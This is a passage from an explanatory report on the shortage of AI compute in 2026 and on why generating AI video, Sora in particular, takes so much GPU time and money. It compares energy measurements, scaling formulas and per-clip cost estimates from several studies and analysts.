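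Memory was another bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and mount next to the processor in a step called packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity therefore delays the finished chip. The three big memory producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold most of their 2026 supply by April, and The Economist reported that demand would probably exceed supply for at least three more years. To make more, they needed new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, which few companies can build.

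Agents also caused a shortage of CPUs, the ordinary processors that coordinate the steps of a long task. Morgan Stanley estimated that a system running agents needs one CPU for every GPU, while a chatbot needs one for every 12 GPUs.

Finished chips also need a building and electricity. According to Tech Brew, the head of one cloud company told the Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". Some data centers generate their own electricity, but Heim said that gas turbine makers had seen no growth for a decade and could not suddenly multiply their output. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data center projects in 2025, by one count cited by The Economist. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban large data centers until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill.

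It is unclear which of these limits mattered most. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were not enough chips to fill the data centers then under construction. If he was right, chips were the tighter limit that spring, and more power would have helped little in the short run. Power would still have been the tighter limit for a company that had chips on order but no electricity to run them.

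Even very large deals could not end the shortage quickly. On 20 April Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of server capacity, but just under a fifth of that was due by the end of the year. A company that wanted more compute for one product that spring often had to take it from another, as OpenAI did when it closed Sora.

### Capacity in autumn 2026

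GPUs were still expensive in the autumn. The median on-demand price in August was $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200, according to Akash Network (2026), a company that rents out GPUs. These figures are not comparable with the one-year contract price of $2.35 in March, because on-demand rental usually costs more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), last updated in November, gave almost the same H100 median, so the price may have levelled off. But Kavout's *Why are Nvidia H100 GPU rental prices surging* reported that at least one large provider, Nebius, raised its on-demand H100 price by about 17% from 1 October. The market research firm TrendForce expected server memory prices to keep rising until late 2027.

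Demand had kept growing. OpenRouter's token traffic nearly tripled between March and July (Asplund, 2026, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*), although much of the increase went to cheap Chinese models. In September, nearly all of OpenRouter's most active apps were agents. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that Codex agents produced 99.8% of the text that the company's staff generated with its models each week.

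By then AI companies were selling personal agents, which run errands such as answering email and booking tickets, and can keep working while their owner does something else. An agent that is always on uses far more compute than a chatbot that waits for questions. xAI, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, launched an agent called Grok Bot in August, and by early November it had 800,000 paid weekly users (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). When a user complained on 1 November about reaching the weekly limit sooner than usual, Musk replied that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Wright, 2026, *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok*).

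The next day Adam Fry, who runs the consumer side of ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, were "on the compute heavy side". Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered Dots only to subscribers paying $100 a month. GPT-6 Astra had done all of the Dots' work until then, but OpenAI began to send some tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Fry expected more efficient computing to bring the cost down quickly.

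Musk was complaining about money, and a product can lose money even when chips are plentiful, but scarcity makes the loss worse by raising the price of every GPU-hour. xAI and OpenAI responded much as Anthropic had in March, by restricting what customers could use. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high'* reported that ChatGPT users were also complaining about new limits that week.

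Anthropic had meanwhile become much less cautious about overbuilding. In an updated filing for its planned share listing, reported by Forlini, it disclosed purchase commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The filing also listed failure to secure even more compute as a major risk to the business.

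## Why does generating a video take so much computation?

Generating a short video keeps a GPU busy for much longer than generating a typical chatbot answer does. A model like Sora works on the whole clip at once and repeats that work dozens of times before the picture is clear.

OpenAI has not published Sora's size or the settings it ran with, so the best evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and test. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) studied one of them, WAN2.1 from the Chinese company Alibaba, in detail. All three researchers work at Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models, and they chose WAN2.1 because it was then the site's most downloaded text-to-video model.

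### From prompt to clip

Sora and WAN2.1 are both diffusion transformers. A transformer is a neural network that works on tokens, and the GPT models are also transformers. Diffusion is a way of making something new by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to real videos, and the model learns to estimate that noise. The trained model then starts with only noise and a written prompt, and removes a little noise at a time until a new video remains.

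WAN2.1 first uses a text encoder, a separate language network, to turn the prompt into 512 tokens. The encoder pads short prompts and cuts off long ones, so a detailed description takes no more computation than a single word.

The model then lays out random noise as a grid of video tokens. Working directly on pixels would be far too slow, because 81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels contain nearly 75 million of them. WAN2.1 uses a compressed version of the video, in which each token covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames. For T frames that are H pixels high and W pixels wide, the number of tokens is:

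(1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

The formula adds 1 because the first frame gets its own layer of tokens. For 81 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels (5.4 seconds of video at 15 frames per second), it gives 21.25 × 45 × 80, or about 76,000 tokens.

Nearly all the computation happens in the next stage, denoising. At each step, the whole grid passes through the 32 layers of the transformer. Every layer compares the video tokens with one another and with the prompt, then processes each token separately. The model then estimates the noise in the grid and removes part of it. The next step starts from the slightly cleaner grid.

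WAN2.1 normally generates a clip in 50 steps, each with two passes through the transformer. One pass uses the prompt and the other leaves it out, and the model uses the difference between the results to move the clip closer to what the user asked for. A single clip therefore takes 100 passes.

After the last step, a decoder turns the tokens into full-size frames. Like the text encoder at the start, it runs only once per clip, and it adds little to the total computation.

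### Why longer clips cost so much more

Self-attention, the step that compares video tokens with one another, takes more computation than any other part of each pass. It keeps the clip consistent. If a ball rolls behind a chair in the first second, the same ball has to come out the other side in the third, so the tokens for later frames need information from earlier ones.

WAN2.1 compares every token in a video with every other token. With 76,000 tokens there are nearly 6 billion pairs. The model makes all of these comparisons in each of its 32 layers, and it runs through the layers 100 times. That comes to about 19 trillion comparisons for 5.4 seconds of video. A clip with twice as many tokens has four times as many pairs.

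Other parts of the work grow more slowly. Delavande and colleagues counted the multiplications and additions in each part of the smaller WAN2.1 model, which has 1.3 billion weights. In their notation, ℓ is the number of video tokens, m is the number of text tokens (512) and d is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers describe each token (2,048). One layer then needs the following operations in each pass:

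- 8ℓd² + 4ℓ²d to compare the video tokens with one another
- 4ℓd² + 4md² + 4ℓmd to compare them with the prompt
- 16ℓd² to process each token separately

The term 4md² is tiny here. Without it, the total simplifies to 4dℓ × (ℓ + 7d + m), or 4dℓ × (ℓ + 14,848) with this model's numbers. For a clip of only a few thousand tokens, 14,848 is much larger than ℓ, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. At 76,000 tokens, ℓ is much larger than 14,848, so the computation grows almost with the square of the number of tokens, and the squared term, 4ℓ²d, makes up about 84% of the total.

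Doubling a clip from 81 frames (5.4 seconds) to 162 frames (10.8 seconds) multiplies the computation by about 3.5, so one 10.8-second clip takes about 75% more computation than two 5.4-second clips. The factor gets closer to four as clips get longer. Raising the resolution has an even larger effect because doubling both the height and the width produces four times as many tokens, which take about 14 times the computation.

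The number of denoising steps matters less. Each step does the same work on the same grid, so 100 steps take twice as much computation as 50.

Generating the standard 81-frame clip takes about 180,000 trillion operations. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion a second at the precision used here, but real programs never reach that speed. Delavande and colleagues found that WAN2.1 reached 45.6% of it, which implies about 400 seconds per clip, close to the 410 seconds they measured.

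### Testing the formula

That close match is partly expected, because Delavande and colleagues got the 45.6% by fitting their formula to their own timings. Applying the same percentage to clips of very different sizes is a better test. They ran the small WAN2.1 model on one H100 and changed one setting at a time, varying the resolution from 256 by 256 pixels to 3,520 by 1,980, the length from 4 frames to 100, and the number of steps from 1 to 200. They ran each setting twice as a warm-up, then measured five more runs.

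The formula predicted energy use well, with average errors of 1.9% when the number of steps changed, 6.6% when the length changed and 11.6% when the resolution changed. Its errors for running time were similar or slightly larger. The chip drew close to its maximum of 700 watts throughout, so energy is a good measure of GPU time in these tests. One H100 working at full power for an hour uses 700 watt-hours (Wh).

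An earlier study had similar results. Li, Jiang and Tiwari (2024) measured 2-second clips from Open-Sora, an open model unconnected with OpenAI, and found that energy use grew nearly in proportion to the square of the resolution. According to Delavande and colleagues, this was the only previously published study of the energy used to generate video.

The team then compared seven open models at their default settings, using 50 prompts for each. The energy figures below cover the GPU, CPU and memory, but the GPU used more than 80% of the total in every case.

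| Model | Steps | Frame size (pixels) | Frames | Clip length | Time on one H100 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 16 | 1.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.14 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 512 × 704 | 121 | 5.0 s | 9.7 s | 3.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 49 | 6.1 s | 51 s | 9.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 49 | 6.1 s | 124 s | 25 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 64 | 480 × 848 | 84 | 2.8 s | 263 s | 52 Wh |
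| WAN2.1, 1.3 billion weights | 50 | 720 × 1,280 | 81 | 5.4 s | 410 s | 90 Wh |
| WAN2.1, 14 billion weights | 50 | 720 × 1,280 | 81 | 5.4 s | 1,875 s | 415 Wh |

WAN2.1 used the most energy per clip, almost 3,000 times as much as AnimateDiff, which used the least. But AnimateDiff made a small, short clip in four steps, while the larger WAN2.1 model needed more than half a GPU-hour to make five seconds of 720p video. Delavande and colleagues did not score the clips' quality, so the table doesn't show how much of the extra energy went into better video.

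The two WAN2.1 models are easier to compare because they made clips of the same size. The larger one has about 11 times as many weights but used only 4.6 times the energy. The formula helps explain this, because the number of weights grows with the square of the model's width, while the formula's squared term grows only in proportion to the width. A large share of the computation comes from the size of the clip and would remain even in a fairly small model.

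The design of the model also matters. LTX-Video generated more than twice as many frames as CogVideoX-2B, at a similar size, using less than half the energy. Frame count and resolution are therefore a poor guide to the energy use of a model whose internal design is unknown.

### Video, images and text

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Michigan, compared the energy used to generate video with that used for other kinds of output. They tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and newer B200 GPUs, using serving software similar to what companies run for their customers. They counted only the energy used by the GPUs.

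Generating one video used between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, or about 7 to 322 Wh. That was usually 10 to 100 times as much as generating an image, and sometimes more. HunyuanVideo, from the Chinese company Tencent, used the most because it made 129 frames at 720p. Larger models did not always use more energy. A version of CogVideoX with 5 billion weights used more than WAN2.1 with 14 billion, largely because its default frames were bigger.

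Both studies tested the larger WAN2.1 model, so their results can be compared. Based on figures from Chung and colleagues, the model used about 80 Wh per clip at 480 by 832 pixels. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh per clip for the GPU alone at 720 by 1,280. The larger frame has 2.3 times as many pixels, and the clip took 4.5 times the energy. The studies also used different chips and software, but the increase roughly matches the scaling formula.

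Text answers used much less energy. An ordinary chat reply averaged 184 joules, about 0.05 Wh, so the video that used the least energy in the study took about 140 times as much, and the one that used the most took about 6,300 times as much. Replies from models that reason at length before answering used more energy than ordinary replies, averaging 4,625 joules, because they were about ten times as long and each token also took more energy. A video took between 6 and 250 times as much energy as one of these longer replies.

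The gap makes sense given how each kind of model works. The average chat reply was 717 tokens long, and a language model generates each token once. WAN2.1 processes 76,000 tokens 100 times, or more than 7 million in all. The models differ in size, so the ratio of these token counts is not the ratio of computation, but it shows how much more a video model has to process.

These comparisons are uncertain because they depend on which image is used as the baseline. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* estimated that a WAN2.1 clip takes about 30 times as much energy as an image, based on an earlier average of 2.9 Wh per image. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's environmental effects, cites 1,141 joules for an image from Stable Diffusion 3, about a ninth as much. With that image as the baseline, the same clip would take nearly 300 times as much energy as an image.

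The figures for a single video model can vary even more. The same review cites an MIT Technology Review figure of 3.4 million joules for a five-second CogVideoX clip, more than 40 times what Delavande and colleagues measured for CogVideoX-5B. The two tests probably used different versions of the model at different resolutions, but an article could report either result as "the energy needed to make an AI video".

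The comparison with text also depends on what the text model is doing. At 4,625 joules each, about 70 reasoning replies would use as much energy as one 90 Wh clip. A coding agent might call its model that many times during a long task, so the coding products that OpenAI favored over Sora can also need a lot of computation.

### Batching

A company can make text cheaper to generate by serving many people on the same chip at once, which engineers call batching. To generate each token, the chip has to fetch the language model's weights from memory, and a large model's weights take up many gigabytes. The calculation for a single user is small by comparison, so the chip is idle much of the time while the data arrives. If 100 people are using the model, the chip can fetch the weights once and use them to calculate everyone's next token.

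Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A chip draws some power even when it has little to calculate, and a larger batch wastes less of it. The gains shrink once the chip is fully busy. One coding model approached that point with a batch of about 512 requests, while DeepSeek R1, a much larger model running on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

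Memory usually limits how many requests a chip can handle at once, because the chip has to store a record of each conversation. One model with 32 billion weights could handle 512 chat requests at once but only 128 reasoning requests, whose records are longer. Adding a second GPU can save energy because the extra memory makes room for more requests. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could handle only 64 requests at once on one H100 but 2,048 on two, and the energy per token fell by 68%.

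Video generation gains almost no efficiency from processing several people's requests together. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* estimates that an H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to stay busy with self-attention, and about 600 for the layers that process tokens separately. A single clip provides tens of thousands. The model already uses each weight for every token in the clip, so adding a second person's clip doubles the work.

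Jegham, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni found in *Lights, Camera, Carbon* (2026) that raising the batch size from one clip to four changed the energy per video by no more than 3.3%, according to *Measured from the feed*, a 2026 study of AI video's environmental footprint by Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues. Splitting one clip across several GPUs gets it to the customer sooner, but doesn't increase the number of clips the GPUs make per hour.

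This makes busy periods harder for a video service to manage. A text service can often put more requests into each batch and answer everyone a little more slowly. When all its chips are busy, a video service has to queue requests, turn people away or find more GPUs. Coignion and colleagues recorded the public clips on Sora's website for 54 days in early 2026 and found that the average rate of new clips was 62% of the rate in the busiest hours. If OpenAI had reserved enough chips for those hours and used them only for Sora, they would have been idle more than a third of the time. OpenAI may have used them for other work at quieter times, but it has not said so.

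Newer chips have also helped text more than video. Chung and colleagues found that, at comparable speeds, the B200 typically used 35% less energy than the H100 for language models but only 4% less for video. The B200 probably saved more GPU time than energy on video, because it can draw more power than the H100, up to 1,000 watts. If both chips ran near full power, the B200 would have finished a clip in about two-thirds of the H100's time.

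### Estimates for commercial models

Companies that sell AI video have good reason to make their models cheaper to run than the open ones that researchers download. They can cut the number of steps, reuse earlier calculations or do the arithmetic at lower precision. But none of the big commercial services lets outsiders take measurements on its GPUs, so researchers have to estimate how much computation their models use.

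Jegham and her co-authors estimated each model's energy use from what is known about its design and the settings a user can observe. Coignion and colleagues reproduce their figures for an 8-second clip at 720p. Google's Veo 3 had the lowest estimate, at 30.8 Wh, followed by Veo 3.1 at 39.5 Wh. The estimates for two versions of ByteDance's Seedance were 80 and 102 Wh. Those for the open models were far higher, at 383 Wh for the larger WAN2.1 model and between 411 and 479 Wh for two versions of HunyuanVideo. The figures include no estimate for Sora.

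The commercial models therefore used between about a sixteenth and a quarter as much energy as the open ones. If Google and ByteDance ran them on H100s at full power, an assumption made only to compare the figures, a Veo 3 clip would take less than three minutes of GPU time and a Seedance 1.5 clip just under nine.

These estimates are rough, despite their decimal places. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh of GPU energy when the larger WAN2.1 model generated 81 frames. By their formula, an 8-second clip at 24 frames per second, or 192 frames, should need well over 1,000 Wh, not the estimated 383 Wh. Jegham and her co-authors may have assumed faster software or a lower frame rate. The estimates for Veo and Seedance could be wrong by a similar factor, and only Google and ByteDance have the data to check them.

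Even so, errors of this size can't explain the gap between video and text. Altman has said that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, and Google has published a figure of 0.24 Wh for a typical Gemini text prompt (Adolf, 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*). The commercial video estimates are roughly 90 to 425 times as high. Google's figure also includes the energy used by idle machines, so the gap could be wider in a like-for-like comparison.

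### What remains unknown about Sora

We can't use WAN2.1's formula to calculate how much computation Sora's clips take, because OpenAI has not published Sora 2's width, its number of layers or steps, or how many pixels each token covers. A model that packed twice as many frames into each token would have about half as many tokens, and could make the same clip with less than a third of the computation. A version that needed 10 steps instead of WAN2.1's 50 would cut the computation by four-fifths.

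Even the square law might not apply to Sora 2. It assumes that every token attends to every other, but some video models limit each token to a smaller region of the clip, which Delavande and colleagues note would change how computation grows with length and resolution. They tested the public version of WAN2.1, which made silent clips, without several known ways of speeding it up. Sora 2 also generated speech and sound effects, and nobody has published a measurement of how much computation those add.

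Sora's total computation also depended on the length and resolution of the clips people made. In WAN2.1's formula, a 10-second clip at 720p takes about 16 times as much computation as a 5-second clip at 480p, if both have 24 frames per second. Of the 3.3 million public videos that Coignion and colleagues recorded on Sora's website, 76% lasted five seconds and 80% were at 480p. Clips in the app typically ran for about 10 seconds, so the website was probably a poor guide to what people made in the app.

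Carbon Trust and DIMPACT's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* also says that a lack of data makes the emissions of generative AI hard to quantify. Coignion and colleagues dealt with the problem by adjusting WAN2.1's formula until it matched the estimate for Seedance 1.5. For the mix of clips from Sora's website, the adjusted formula gave an average of 24.4 Wh and 125 seconds of H100 time per video. The energy rose to about 100 Wh per video when they included idle chips, servers, cooling, training and storage.

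Seedance was one of several possible comparisons for Sora. The same average clip would have needed about 38 seconds on an H100 if Sora was as efficient as Veo 3 is estimated to be, and almost 10 minutes if it was as inefficient as the newer HunyuanVideo.

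## What did one clip cost to make?

OpenAI never published the cost of a Sora clip. The figure most articles repeat, $1.30 for ten seconds, came from an analyst outside the company. Other figures range from less than a cent to several dollars, partly because the clips differ in length and size, and partly because some are prices rather than costs.

GPU time probably made up most of the cost of generating a clip. An estimate then needs only two numbers, the time the GPUs spend on the clip and the price of that time:

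cost per clip = GPU-minutes × price per GPU-hour ÷ 60

At $2 per GPU-hour, each GPU-minute costs 3.3 cents. Two dollars is a reasonable estimate for an H100 while the Sora app was open, when one-year contracts cost between $1.70 and $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. The rental price already includes electricity, cooling, the building and the owner's profit. OpenAI probably paid a different rate, because big AI developers usually sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time. They rarely disclose the price.

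### The $1.30 estimate

Deepak Mathivanan, a financial analyst, estimated for Forbes in November 2025 that a 10-second clip cost $1.30 to make. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* quotes the passage that explains the estimate. Mathivanan assumed that a clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time and that a GPU cost just under $2 an hour to rent. His estimate implies a rate of about $1.95 an hour.

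He also described the 40 minutes as 8 to 10 minutes on four GPUs running at once. At 8 minutes, the total is only 32 GPU-minutes, which would cost $1.04 at his rate. The number of GPUs affects the estimate even more. If OpenAI used two GPUs per clip for the same 10 minutes, the cost would fall to 65 cents, and with eight it would rise to $2.60. A user can time how long a clip takes to arrive, but can't see how many GPUs worked on it or how long the request waited in a queue.

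AJ Kourabi, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, thought the estimate seemed reasonable. His opinion carries some weight because SemiAnalysis studies AI hardware closely, but he was judging another analyst's assumptions without a measurement from OpenAI to check them against.

Forbes also compared the estimate with the $1 that OpenAI charged developers for a 10-second clip, and concluded that it "checks out" if OpenAI was not yet building a profit into that price. This is weak support because it depends on that assumption. Mathivanan's estimate implies that OpenAI lost 30 cents on every clip it sold at $1. If OpenAI was instead making a profit, each clip cost less than $1 and his estimate was too high.

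The claim that each Sora video uses a kilowatt-hour of electricity assumes the same 40 minutes of GPU time as the $1.30 figure, so the two are not independent estimates. Reclaimed Systems' *Every Sora AI video burns 1 Kilowatt hour* multiplied Mathivanan's 40 minutes by 1,300 watts, an allowance for one H100 and its cooling. It reported 936 watt-hours, although the multiplication gives 867.

An earlier estimate for the first Sora was far lower. *Under The Hood*, an analysis of how the model worked by the investment firm Factorial Funds, calculated that an H100 GPU could make at most about five minutes of video an hour. The visual effects site fxguide called this an "accepted working estimate" in *1st SORA music video, How SORA is evolving & guessing possible pricing*. At that rate, ten seconds of video would take at least 2 GPU-minutes and cost about 7 cents.

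That is about a twentieth of Mathivanan's figure. Sora 2 was a newer model that also produced sound, so it may well have needed more computation, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it needed 20 times as much.

### What OpenAI charged

OpenAI's prices are the only figures here that came from the company. Its price list for developers, *Flagship models*, gives $0.10 per second for Sora 2 at 720p, or $1 for a ten-second clip. The model's page, *Sora 2*, gives the same price and confirms that the output included sound.

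Sora 2 Pro cost $0.30 per second at 720p, $0.50 at 1,024 by 1,792 pixels, and $0.70 at 1080p, so a ten-second clip cost $3, $5 or $7. The price list has a second set of rates at half these amounts, probably for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and don't need back immediately. At the half-price rate, ten seconds of the non-Pro Sora 2 model cost 50 cents.

People using the app could make 30 clips a day for free. Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* (2025) reported on 30 October that OpenAI had begun selling ten extra clips for $4 through Apple's App Store, or 40 cents each before any commission to Apple. OpenAI therefore charged $1, 40 cents or nothing for a Sora 2 clip, although each probably took a similar amount of computation.

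A clip could cost more or less to make than its price. A company may sell at a loss to attract customers, or the price may include a profit. A seller that is short of chips can charge more than its costs because customers will pay it. OpenAI also had to recover costs that don't belong to any one clip, such as training and staff.

When he announced the extra clips, Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, wrote that the economics were "completely unsustainable". This doesn't confirm that each clip was very expensive, as is sometimes assumed, because it would have been true at a much lower cost too. Someone who used all 30 free clips every day and paid nothing would have cost OpenAI $39 a day at $1.30 per clip. At 10 cents per clip, the same person would still have cost $3 a day, or about $90 a month. Peebles also said that OpenAI would have to reduce the free allowance because it would not have enough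 GPUs as the app grew.

OpenAI's prices are also a poor guide to cost because of how it set them. It charged by the second, so customers paid twice as much for a 20-second clip as for a 10-second one. By the formula for WAN2.1, Alibaba's open video model, the longer clip needs about 3.8 times as much computation at 720p and 24 frames per second. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and OpenAI charged Sora 2 Pro customers 2.3 times as much for 1080p video, but by the same formula it needs nearly five times as much computation.

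Sora's computation may have grown more slowly than WAN2.1's, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower margin or a larger loss on long, sharp clips to keep its prices easy to understand. Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API* reported that OpenAI limited clips to 12 seconds when the API opened. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation*, later allowed 20 seconds but warned that longer clips and 1080p "can take materially longer" to finish.

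Sora 2 Pro's higher price probably reflected more computation, at least in part. OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* lists the model's speed as "slowest". But OpenAI's documents don't suggest that it took exactly three times as long as the standard model, and customers who wanted footage good enough for an advertisement could afford to pay more anyway.

### What open models cost to run

At $2 an hour, the H100 timings that Delavande and colleagues measured for open models convert as follows:

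- The larger WAN2.1 model, with 14 billion weights, took 1,875 seconds, which costs $1.04.
- The smaller one, with 1.3 billion weights, took 410 seconds, or 23 cents.
- LTX-Video took 9.7 seconds, or about half a cent.

These clips lasted only 5 to 5.4 seconds. Computation rises faster than clip length, so doubling the amounts would not give the cost of a 10-second clip.

By the formula, a 10-second clip from the smaller WAN2.1 model at 15 frames per second, the rate used in the tests, would take about 21 minutes and cost 69 cents. At a smoother 24 frames per second, it would take about 50 minutes and cost $1.68, more than Mathivanan's estimate for Sora 2. The larger model would cost at least $1.90 even at 15 frames per second. His figure of 40 minutes is therefore plausible for a model of this type running on ordinary research software.

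A commercial service would normally be faster than these untuned research setups. fal.ai, a company that runs image and video models for other businesses, could produce a 720p clip from Alibaba's model in 20 seconds and hoped to reach 10, according to the notes to an interview with its staff in Latent Space's *A Technical History of Generative Media*. Twenty seconds costs about a cent on one GPU, or about 9 cents if fal.ai split the work among eight GPUs to return the clip sooner. Both figures are well below the 23 cents for the smaller WAN2.1 model in the laboratory, although a fast version may also have lower picture quality.

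Newer open models were also much faster. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of whether video models can predict what happens next in a scene, reports about 30 seconds per clip on one H100 for LTX2.3 and about 5 minutes for Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5. At those speeds, a 5-second clip costs between 2 and 17 cents. Wan2.2-14B took about a sixth as long as the larger version of WAN2.1, which nominally has the same number of weights.

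Some of that difference may come from lower resolution. The *WorldReasonBench* clips ranged from 480p to 720p, and a 720p clip takes roughly 4.5 times as much computation as a 480p one. The number of denoising steps could also have differed. Unless both settings are known, a 5-second clip from a 14-billion-weight model could cost 17 cents or $1.04.

### An estimate from the worldwide industry

In November 2026, Coignion and colleagues built a model to estimate how much electricity and hardware all the world's text-to-video services used, including training and idle chips. Their figures for energy and GPUs convert easily into dollars, though they did not calculate what OpenAI paid for a clip.

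Their average clip uses 24.4 watt-hours and takes just over 2 GPU-minutes on an H100. That GPU time costs about 7 cents. The figure covers only the time the GPU spends working on the clip.

They also estimated that the industry needed 72,600 GPUs to make 7.16 billion videos in 2026. If companies rented all those GPUs for the full year, the calculation would be:

72,600 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 = $1.27 billion

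$1.27 billion ÷ 7.16 billion videos = about 18 cents per video

The 18 cents pays for 5.3 GPU-minutes. About 7 cents is for generating the clip, as before. About 4 cents is for idle time, because Coignion and colleagues assumed that GPUs would generate video for only about 63% of the hours they were available. The remaining 7 cents is for training new models.

The 7 cents for generation depends on how Coignion and colleagues scaled WAN2.1's formula to match the estimate for Seedance 1.5. For an 8-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second, the formula gives 366 watt-hours and the Seedance estimate is 102.1, so they multiplied all their GPU times by the ratio, 0.279. This ratio represents everything a company might do to run a video model more efficiently than a researcher would.

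Matching the formula to Veo 3 instead would give 0.084. Matching it to HunyuanVideo-1.5 would give 1.307, which is worse than the unimproved WAN2.1. Sora 2's figure could have been anywhere in that range, or outside it.

Coignion and colleagues compared their result with market prices. Their Seedance clip needs 525 seconds on an H100, which they priced at $0.30 to $1.20, depending on the type of rental. That is within the $0.07 to $1.50 that one service charged for clips of 5 to 8 seconds. But at $2 an hour, any clip needing about 2 to 45 GPU-minutes would also fall within that range. The comparison therefore rules out very large errors but can't show whether their estimate or Mathivanan's is more accurate.

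Coignion and colleagues also based their model on smaller clips than people usually made in the Sora app. They used the public feed on Sora's website, where clips were short and mostly 480p. The model's average clip lasts 6.5 seconds. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026), a paper on recognising AI video, supports their description of these clips. Its 1,700 clips from the same feed, each by a different user, averaged 6 seconds and 360,000 pixels per frame, compared with 922,000 pixels in a 720p frame.

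The two samples agree about the website, but that probably doesn't mean Sora 2 users preferred small clips. Five seconds at 480p looks more like a standard setting from the older Sora Turbo, and the smallest size on OpenAI's price list for Sora 2 was 720p. Many of the recorded clips may therefore have come from the earlier model. If so, 7 cents would be a reasonable estimate for a clip made on the website but far too low for a typical Sora 2 clip.

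Coignion and colleagues also left sound out of the model to keep the calculation simple, which lowers the estimate for any service that generates speech and sound effects along with the picture.

Training is the least certain part of the 18 cents. Its share is an industry-wide average, based on an assumed 20 to 40 training runs a year and spread over every company's clips, so we can infer little from it about Sora in particular. One of the few published figures for a single run is 665,000 H100-hours for Seaweed-7B, a ByteDance model, which would cost $1.33 million at $2 an hour. That is 13 cents a clip if spread over 10 million clips, but just over a cent if spread over 100 million. OpenAI had already paid to train Sora 2 when the app opened, so making another clip did not add to the training cost.

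### Why the figures differ so much

The figures above describe clips of different sizes and include different costs:

| Source of the figure | Clip | GPU-minutes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathivanan's estimate for Forbes | Sora 2, 10 s | 40 | $1.30 |
| OpenAI's API price | Sora 2, 10 s at 720p | not published | $1.00 |
| OpenAI's API price | Sora 2 Pro, 10 s at 720p | not published | $3.00 |
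| OpenAI's price for extra clips in the app | Sora 2, one clip | not published | $0.40 |
| Factorial Funds | first Sora, 10 s | at least 2 | $0.07 |
| Measured time, larger WAN2.1 | 5.4 s at 720p | 31 | $1.04 |
| Measured time, smaller WAN2.1 | 5.4 s at 720p | 6.8 | $0.23 |
| Measured time, LTX-Video | 5 s at 512 × 704 | 0.2 | $0.005 |
| *WorldReasonBench*, six newer open models | 5 s at 480p to 720p | 0.5 to 5 | $0.02 to $0.17 |
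| Coignion and colleagues, generation only | 6.5 s on average, mostly 480p | 2.1 | $0.07 |
| Coignion and colleagues, with idle time and training | 6.5 s on average, mostly 480p | 5.3 | $0.18 |

A fairer comparison uses the same clip throughout. The Seedance clip in Coignion and colleagues' model lasts 8 seconds at 720p and takes 525 seconds of GPU time. Lengthening it to 10 seconds increases the computation by about 53%, to 13.4 GPU-minutes, which cost 45 cents. The estimate for a standard Sora 2 clip is therefore more than six times the 7 cents estimated for the average website clip with the same model.

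Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption for a 10-second clip | GPU-minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 720p, 24 frames per second, as efficient as Seedance 1.5, $2 an hour | 13.4 | $0.45 |
| As efficient as Veo 3 | 4.0 | $0.13 |
| As inefficient as HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 63 | $2.09 |
| 480p instead of 720p | 2.8 | $0.09 |
| 30 frames per second instead of 24 | 20.5 | $0.68 |
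| GPU rental at $1.70 an hour | 13.4 | $0.38 |
| GPU rental at $2.35 an hour | 13.4 | $0.53 |
| GPUs idle 38% of the time | 21.6 | $0.72 |
| Four attempts for each clip the user keeps | 54 | $1.79 |

The model's efficiency makes the largest difference, a factor of 16 between Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo-1.5. Outsiders also know the least about it. If Mathivanan's figure of 40 GPU-minutes is right, Sora 2 needed three times as much GPU time as Seedance 1.5 for the same clip. That is possible, since Sora 2 was only a few weeks old and OpenAI's engineers had not had much time to speed it up.

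Resolution comes next, with a nearly fivefold difference between 480p and 720p. This explains much of the gap between the estimates for the average website clip and for Sora 2, and the shorter length of the website clips explains most of the rest.

The rental price matters much less. Even the 38% rise in contract prices between October and March adds only 15 cents to the starting estimate. On-demand rental was more expensive, at a median of $3.38 an hour in August 2026, and would raise the starting estimate to 76 cents, but a company with OpenAI's needs would not have rented most of its chips that way.

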